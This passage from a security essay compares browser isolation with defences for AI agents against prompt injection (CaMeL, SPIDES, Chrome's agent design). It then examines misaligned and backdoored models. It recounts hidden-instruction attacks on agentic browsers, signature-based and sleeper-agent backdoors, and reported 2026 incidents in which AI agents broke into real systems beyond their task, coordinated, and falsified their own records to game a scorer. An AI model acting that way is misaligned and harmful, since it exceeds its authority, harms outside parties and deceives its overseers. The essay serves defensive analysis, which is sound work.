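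Google responded with Site Isolation, which limits each renderer process to one website, even when a page embeds a frame from another (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019). The browser process tracks which site each renderer belongs to and withholds other sites' cookies and passwords from it. The change took almost 450,000 lines of code and increased Chrome's memory use by 9 to 13 percent. Pages took at most 2.25 percent longer to show their first content. Google received nine reports of ways around Chrome's same-origin policy in the six months before it turned Site Isolation on for desktop users in mid-2018, and two in the six months after, both of which Site Isolation blocked.

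Chromium's developers also follow a rule for new code, which dates from 2019 according to Willison. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a piece of code may have no more than two of these properties:

- It handles untrustworthy input.
- It is in an unsafe language, such as C++, in which a mistake can corrupt memory.
- It runs with high privilege.

A programmer who needs to read a complicated file from the internet can write the code in a safe language such as Rust, run it in a sandbox, or accept only files that demonstrably come from a trusted company. A sandboxed process can also convert a hostile file into a much simpler format first, as the renderer does with the icon.

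### What attackers still get through

Chromium does not fully follow its own rule. Its network code is written in C++, parses data from anyone on the internet and serves many sites at once, a combination Chromium's developers call "the doom zone". They could run a separate copy for each site, but that would greatly increase the number of processes. Site Isolation is also incomplete, since it does not protect images from other sites and, on Android, covers only sites that users log into, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

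Attackers also still find flaws before Google does. ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) counts eight exploited zero-day flaws that Google fixed in 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* reports the fifth of 2026, in June. The June flaw let a web page run code inside the sandbox, and attackers had probably combined it with a second flaw to escape it. An earlier flaw, covered in Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026), was useful to an attacker who had already taken over a renderer. Because of the sandbox, an attacker who wants control of the whole computer now often needs two flaws instead of one.

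### The model as a renderer

The parts of a browser have rough equivalents in a system built around a language model:

| Browser | Model system | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Model | Taking over a renderer requires a flaw in its code, but a model can be steered with ordinary text |
| Browser process | Harness | The harness often can't tell which text led to a request |
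| Origin of a page | Source of a text | One answer usually draws on several sources |

The first row is the most useful. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* requires developers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, and forbids them to use a model to clean up untrusted data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise call the model an untrusted code generator, although they place its weights in the trusted core. These views are compatible, because outsiders should not be able to alter the weights, but the harness should still check every tool call the model writes.

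One of the Rule of 2's remedies is to rewrite the code in a safe language, but no such language exists for the model itself. Rewriting an inference server in Rust prevents memory errors but doesn't stop the model from obeying an injected instruction. Developers are left with restricting the model's input or its privilege, and Meta's Agents Rule of Two amounts to the same two options.

The comparison with browsers fails because an assistant often has to combine data from different origins. Suppose the secretary asks the office assistant whether a supplier's delivery date clashes with anything in the calendar. The date is in an email from outside, and the calendar belongs to the firm. A system that copied Site Isolation would run the model separately on the email and the calendar and never combine the results, so it could not answer. In an ordinary browser, the user combines information from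 different tabs, which is work that people use an assistant to avoid.

Combining the sources also removes the harness's best check, which is the origin of a request. Chrome's browser process tracks which site each renderer belongs to, so it can refuse a request for the bank's cookies from another site's renderer. Once a model has read both the email and the calendar, its tool calls have no single origin to check.

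### CaMeL's plan, second model and interpreter

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. One plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a second model that has no tools. The first model refers to what the second has read only by the name of a variable.

Edoardo Debenedetti and others developed this into CaMeL in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after more than two years in which he had seen alarmingly little progress. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its three parts. For the secretary's question, with the answer to go to a colleague called Dana, the planning model might write this program in a restricted form of Python:

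```
email = latest_email(sender="supplier")
date = quarantined_model("Which delivery date?", email)
events = calendar_events(date)
send_email(to="Dana", body=events)
```

The steps are as follows:

1. The planning model sees the secretary's request and writes the whole program before anything opens the email.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
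3. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns a date. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each value that records where it came from and who may read it. The date is tagged as coming from the supplier's email.
5. Before each tool call, a short policy program examines the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy for email might require that the recipient be someone who may read the contents.

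If the supplier's email contains an instruction to forward the sales figures, the quarantined model may well follow it and return nonsense instead of a date. But no line of the program fetches the sales figures, and the recipient is fixed. The attacker can only change the value of `date`, so Dana may get the events for the wrong day.

The tags are CaMeL's main addition to Willison's pattern. Suppose the secretary had asked the assistant to send the events to whoever the supplier names in the email. The program would then take the recipient's address from the email, and the supplier could name a competitor even though the two models are separate. The policy can deny the call because the competitor is not allowed to read the calendar.

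The secretary's program leaves one dangerous pair of entry and exit points open, from the supplier's email to the message for Dana, and the supplier can do only a few things through it. The attack surface therefore depends on the request, and an engineer can determine it by reading the program before it runs.

### AgentDojo results and the cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt injection attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. CaMeL also resisted attacks by other researchers. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and with newly generated ones. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 50.4 percent of the time and the generated ones 34.7 percent. Against CaMeL, each kind succeeded less than 7 percent of the time.

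Researchers differ about how serious the drawbacks are. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing programs. *ToolFence* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo and found it much slower than defences that filter text or add a warning to the prompt.

The design doesn't work for some requests. If the secretary tells the assistant to do whatever Dana asks in her latest email, the planning model can't write the steps, because it isn't allowed to read the email. A harness could let it read the email and plan again, but the email's author would then be writing part of the plan. Other isolation designs have the same limit. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper that proposes designs meant to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

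Later work has looked for weaknesses in each part of CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes replacing Python with a small dedicated language that has simple conditions and loops that always end, because even a restricted version of Python has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, to check a plan before the interpreter runs it.

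*Can CaMeLs Talk?* finds that protecting each agent in a multi-agent system with CaMeL does not protect the system as a whole. An attacker can plant an instruction in a database that one agent reads. If that agent passes the text on, the next agent's planning model may treat it as a trusted request. The system therefore has to track which text is trusted as messages pass between agents, much as a browser tracks which site a frame came from.

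Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to fit into the design, because they normally look at the screen before deciding what to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write one program in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. A quarantined model examines the screenshots, and a separate check stops the program if it detects an attack. The attacker can't add a step, but what the screen shows still determines which branch the program takes.

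### Browsers with built-in agents

An *agentic browser* has a model that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recounts how the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, attacked one of the first, Perplexity's Comet. The team hid instructions in a web page, for instance as white text on a white background. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed the hidden instructions and fetched a one-time password from the user's email. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the page from reading the mailbox, but it did not stop Comet, because Comet acted as the user.

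Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. In their tests, an agent did a task on a page with private data, such as an airline booking, and then visited a second page where an attacker had planted a request for that data. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted into the second page. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92 of 150. The researchers wrote these attacks by hand. The rates were generally higher on browsers where they could automate the search for better wording.

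Agents can also break the same-origin policy when there is no attacker. The researchers embedded a page with private data in a frame on another site's page, then asked an agent to summarise everything visible and type the summary into a box on the outer page. The open-source browser BrowserOS copied the private data every time.

Wang and colleagues built a defence, SOPGuard, that labels each piece of data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a page with a different origin. It stopped every violation in their own tests and slowed the browser by 2 to 6 percent.

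*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's mixture of hard limits and model-based checks for Chrome. The planning model reads web pages directly, so Google assumes that an injection can mislead it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then approves or rejects each action. It sees only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content. Google based this design partly on CaMeL and the two-model pattern.

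Chrome's design also limits the agent to two sets of origins, one that it may only read and another on which it may also click and type. A recipe site might belong to the first set and a grocery shop to the second. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from any other origin, such as advertisements. A component that never sees web content decides which origins a task needs. The first version tracked only the second set, so it could not yet give the recipe site less access than the shop.

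Chrome asks the user for confirmation before the agent visits a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message. The model has no direct access to saved passwords. Google pays up to $20,000 to researchers who break these boundaries.

This design is closer to Site Isolation than to CaMeL. A hijacked planner can still misuse the sites in its set, but it can't reach others, such as the user's bank, unless the gating component allows it. The critic is a language model and can make mistakes, so the limits that ordinary code enforces are more reliable.

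### Labels inside a page

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that restoring the same-origin policy is the wrong goal for agents. The policy is too weak to stop an attacker from having an agent post a user's account details in a public comment on the same site. It is also too strict for tasks a user may want done across sites, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops and putting them in a note-taking app.

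Their system instead has the site's operator label the parts of a page. On a shop's page, the price is trusted, a customer's review is untrusted, and the saved bank card number is private to the user and the shop. The agent sees variables in place of the review and the card number. It can ask to see what is behind them, but the harness treats everything the agent does afterwards as possibly influenced by that text.

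Let $R_{\text{ctx}}$ be the set of parties allowed to know everything the agent has seen, and $R_{\text{arg}}$ the set allowed to know what it now wants to send. Sending it to origin $o$ is a permitted flow if

$$o \in R_{\text{arg}} \cap R_{\text{ctx}}$$

After the agent has looked at the card number, both sets contain only the user and the shop, so a note-taking app is not a permitted recipient. If no untrusted text has influenced the agent, the harness still lets it type the number there, on the assumption that the user wanted this. If the agent has also read the review, the harness asks the user first. On a site where the user may have an account, the agent can click or submit a form only if its context contains no untrusted text or the user approves.

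To test this, the researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. Whenever a model had read untrusted text, they let the attacker choose its output instead of searching for wording that would fool the model. Barth and colleagues had similarly assumed that the attacker controls the renderer.

| Defence | Successful attacks, across five models |
|---|---|
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% |
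| UCM, which hides text written by a site's users | 4.6–6.8% |
| SPIDES | 0% |

SPIDES completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and it completed more than UCM with every model. With Claude Opus 5.5, it also completed more than an agent with no defence, partly because the undefended agent refused some tasks when it could see passwords.

A zero in this test means more than a zero against a fixed set of injections, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. But it depends on labels that website operators would have to add and keep correct as pages change, and few have a reason to start before agents use the labels. The labels also can't distinguish some recipients on the same site from each other.

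The test also used a simulated user who always recognised unsafe requests. Real users often don't, as Anthropic's experiment with coding agents showed. SPIDES asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task. The design stops an attacker from acting without approval, but an attack can still succeed if the user carelessly approves it.

### False content without a command

Suppose a thief sends the firm an invoice that looks like a supplier's but gives the thief's bank account number, and the secretary asks the assistant to pay it. The email contains no instruction for a model to resist. Under CaMeL, the planning model would write a sensible program, the quarantined model would copy the number correctly, and the firm would pay the thief. Kim and colleagues classify this separately as *malicious data injection*, which also includes malicious software packages that an agent installs.

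Isolation can help a little here. CaMeL's interpreter records that the number came from an email, so a policy could hold the payment until a person approves it. That person would need to check the number against a source other than the email. A better program would take the number from the firm's own supplier records and use the email only for the amount, which the firm could compare with the order.

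A policy on tool calls can't stop the assistant from repeating a false claim in its summary of the morning's mail, because the secretary asked for the summary. Browsers have the same limit, and Barth and colleagues left phishing outside the scope of their design because a sandboxed renderer displays a fake bank page just as it displays the real one. Chrome shows the site's address and warns about known phishing sites, but a person who reads only an assistant's summary may never see the address.

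Google draws a similar line when it decides what to fix. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* describes a policy that treats harmful actions by Chrome's AI as serious security bugs, but not strange or wrong answers. The rule is workable for sorting bug reports, but a firm loses as much money when a false summary leads it to pay a thief as when its assistant makes the payment itself.

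## Checking the assumption that the model can be trusted

CaMeL keeps the supplier's email away from the planning model, and its interpreter treats an address that the planning model writes into the program as if it came from the secretary. This is safe only if the planning model, having read only the secretary's request, writes a program that serves the secretary. SPIDES makes a similar assumption when it lets an agent type a card number because no untrusted text has influenced the agent. Both designs guard against attacks by outsiders but offer much less protection against a *misaligned model*, which pursues ends its developers and users did not intend.

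### A program without aims

Manadhata and Wing place the attacker in the program's environment. The program may have flaws, but it has no aims of its own. A missing length check has no effect until somebody sends an overlong input, so it makes sense to count the places where input can arrive.

Suppose the firm lets only the secretary send text to the office assistant and blocks email, web pages and shared documents from outside. Strangers then have almost no way to attack it. But the assistant can still send email from the firm's account, and if the model tends to misuse that account, the metric will not reflect it.

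Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the model's weights as trusted but not the commands it writes. The operator therefore has to protect the weights file and check where it came from, while other software checks each command.

The survey lists five kinds of adversary: outside users, people who supply content, supply-chain attackers, insiders, and outside services that an attacker has taken over. In each case, a person misuses or tampers with the system, and the list does not include a model that acquired bad aims in ordinary training.

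Whether the model belongs in the core depends on what the firm requires. If email may go only to listed addresses, a few lines of code in the harness can enforce this whatever the model writes. But no such code exists to ensure that the morning summary is accurate, so the firm has to rely on the model for that.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a trusted component can do harm even when all its inputs are benign. His example was a *compiler*, a program that translates human-readable source code into machine code.

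1. Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this. He therefore made the compiler recognise its own source code as well, and add both changes to the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both changes from the source code.

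The source code of the compiler and the login program was now clean, but every compiler built from that source still added the password, without needing any hostile input.

David Wheeler later published a test for this trick. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the output matches, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source, the suspect compiler is clean unless the unrelated one contains the same trick.

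People cannot read a language model's weights, just as they cannot read machine code, and the training data and training program correspond to the source code. But Wheeler's test isn't practical for a large model, because a second training run costs as much as the first and small differences in the order of the arithmetic usually lead to different weights. Even a perfect match would prove less than it does for a compiler, because people can learn what a compiler will do by reading its source code, but they can't learn what a model will do by reading its training data. A digital signature on the weights doesn't show what the model will do either, only that the firm has the file the developer released.

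### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues asked whether a buyer could find one. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company wants a way to get any application approved by slightly changing it.

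One of their constructions uses a *digital signature*, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Let $f$ be the honest program. The company delivers a program $f'$ that reads a message $m$ and a signature $\sigma$ from unimportant details of the application $x$:

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature for } m \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

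The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but without the key it has practically no chance of producing a valid signature and so seeing $f'$ and $f$ disagree. The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures in a feasible amount of time and that the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. An engineer who could inspect the program might notice the signature check.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple models in which one layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a slightly altered distribution, and detecting the alteration would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. If they are right, no general method can find every backdoor in every kind of model. The proof does not cover language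 models trained in the ordinary way, so their backdoors may still be detectable.

The signature backdoor also makes the damage-effort ratio unreliable, because the bank's testers can measure only their own effort. An attack takes the company almost no effort, but it takes everyone else, including the testers, a practically infinite amount. Goldwasser and other colleagues later proved that, for some simple tasks, a buyer can remove a backdoor without finding it.

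### Sleeper agents

The company still has to send the bank a doctored application. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied a backdoor that, once planted, needs no message from an attacker. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, which often failed to remove the behaviour, especially from the largest models. In a related test, they trained a model on prompts that provoked its bad behaviour without the real trigger. The model learned to misbehave only when the real trigger appeared, so it looked safer than it was. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces it.

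Later results on detection were more encouraging. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the internal numbers of these models after a question such as whether they were doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two records gave a direction, and the researchers measured how far the numbers for a new prompt lay along it. Given one prompt that would lead to bad behaviour and one that would not, this simple measure ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time. They cautioned that a planted backdoor may be unusually easy to detect.

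In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. A firm that rents a model through an interface has the same kind of access as the fourth team.

### Claude models in other people's systems

Researchers had planted the behaviour in all of these experiments. In 2026, developers began to report unplanned cases. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and later found a fourth case. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target, and no outsider sent it instructions. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

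Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now found two forms of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing its task even though others may be harmed.

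The three cases that Anthropic studied in depth differed:

| Model | What it did | What its reasoning contained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Repeated statements that the environment was simulated, despite strong evidence against this |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | A correct conclusion that the company was real, and an assumption that it was part of the exercise |
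| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | A theory that it had reached a copy of the whole internet, which it eventually gave up |

To test whether Mythos 5's statements explained its actions, the researchers restarted it from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of the same evidence, without the history, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

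Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. This is less reassuring because Mythos 5, when questioned afterwards, admitted possible harm more readily if researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have wrongly concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated, and so missed the Mythos 5 case. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests.

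Anthropic's audits before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it is hard to tell what they would do on real systems.

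In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet open and switched off some safety filters during tests, according to its *Incident Report*. Willison quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two challenges and no known real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the affected runs to Mythos 5, out of 43.

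### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that asks them to exploit known flaws in software. The benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

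OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

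Unlike Anthropic's four cases, this one involved both coordination and concealment. The agents researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Some agents risked their own scores in experiments to gather information for the group. Agents also joined the attack after writing that it was outside their task.

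METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 complete records, far too many to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. But the main findings rest on the messages and actions of the agents under investigation, as well as the reasons those agents gave.

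The agents sought a passing score even when getting one required cheating, which their developers did not intend. Neither investigation found evidence that the model had a long-term plan of its own. For an attack-surface analysis, it matters more that there was no outside attacker, because a list of people who could send text to the first agents would not have revealed the danger.

### The surface seen from inside

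To include a misaligned model, an engineer can turn Manadhata and Wing's picture around. The model becomes the attacker, and everything around it becomes the system under attack. Each place where something takes in the model's output is then an entry point. The office assistant has six:

| What the model writes | What takes it in | What the model can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The mail tool, then the recipient | Use of the firm's account |
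| Calendar change | The calendar | Control over staff appointments |
| Web request | Any website | A way to send data out |
| Note | Stored memory | Influence over later runs |
| Summary | The secretary | Influence over what the secretary does next |
| Written reasoning | Any monitor that reads it | A better chance of escaping notice |

An outside attacker needs both an entry point and an exit point, which is why the assistant's attack surface was counted as 24 pairs of them. A misaligned model is already inside the system and needs only an exit point. It also needs no login because the harness has given it the firm's permissions, so its effort for every action is 1, the lowest value on the scale.

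The invented damage scores used earlier give an untrusted model a total of 12, with 5 for email, 4 for a leak through a web request and 3 for a calendar change. If the firm stops accepting email from strangers, the score for outside attackers falls, but the score for an untrusted model stays at 12. Removing the email tool lowers it to 7. An instruction hierarchy gives no firm protection against an untrusted model, because the model itself has to apply it.

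Meta's Agents Rule of Two also becomes stricter if the model itself may be untrustworthy. The rule lets an agent work unsupervised with private data and outside communication if it reads no untrustworthy input. The firm should now treat untrustworthy input as always present, which leaves the agent only one of the other two properties without supervision. The office assistant could read the firm's mail or act on the outside world, but it would need a person's approval to do both.

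Copies of a model also tend to fail together because they have the same weights. If a firm uses one copy to run an assistant and another to check the assistant's tool calls, the tendency that produced a bad call may also lead the checker to approve it. A different model can also approve the bad call if it relies on the first model's reasoning.

### Harm that needs no misaligned model

A firm could reasonably reply that it has more urgent problems. EchoLeak and the attack on Comet needed only a model that followed the wrong text, and a thief's false invoice doesn't even need that. The 2026 incidents happened in tests where developers had told models to break into something and removed the usual safeguards. Anthropic believes its four cases would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.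 On this view, the incidents were failures of least privilege, which engineers already know how to fix.

This argument is right about priorities for the office assistant, but it is less convincing as a reason to stop asking whether the model can be trusted. The engineers had intended to isolate the models and made a mistake. A trustworthy model would have been a second line of defence, but Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

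Developers have started to assess this risk formally. METR ran a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its own models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all situations would probably have come to light. It is less sure about misalignment that appears only in particular situations, where it relies more on other protections to limit the harm.

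Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

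Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but made no redactions. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic because the models' abilities were limited, an argument that stops holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's case on a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. It again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

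### Grounds for trust

Good behaviour in tests is the most common reason to trust a model, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 independent runs has about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. A firm that uses the model a million times can expect it to happen about ten times. More tests help only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic says one limitation of its risk report is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

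Reading a model's written reasoning helped both investigations, but it may become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Interpretability* research looks at the numbers inside a model instead. An engineer who could read the weights as a programmer reads source code could look for bad aims directly. Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to make models fully readable in this way, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems a year earlier,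 as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The practical tools have improved. Anthropic's team can translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and the company uses monitors based on such tools in production. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. In Anthropic's September assessment, for example, an analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The researchers called this evidence weak, even though they had the weights, the complete record and a known incident to explain.

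A firm that rents a model has none of these except its own records. It can ask the developer for an outside review with access to the weights and training data, since that access made the difference between success and failure in the experiment with four teams. It can also trust the model less by enforcing requirements in ordinary code, such as the list of permitted email addresses. To check that summaries of the morning's mail are accurate, someone still has to compare them with the messages from time to time.
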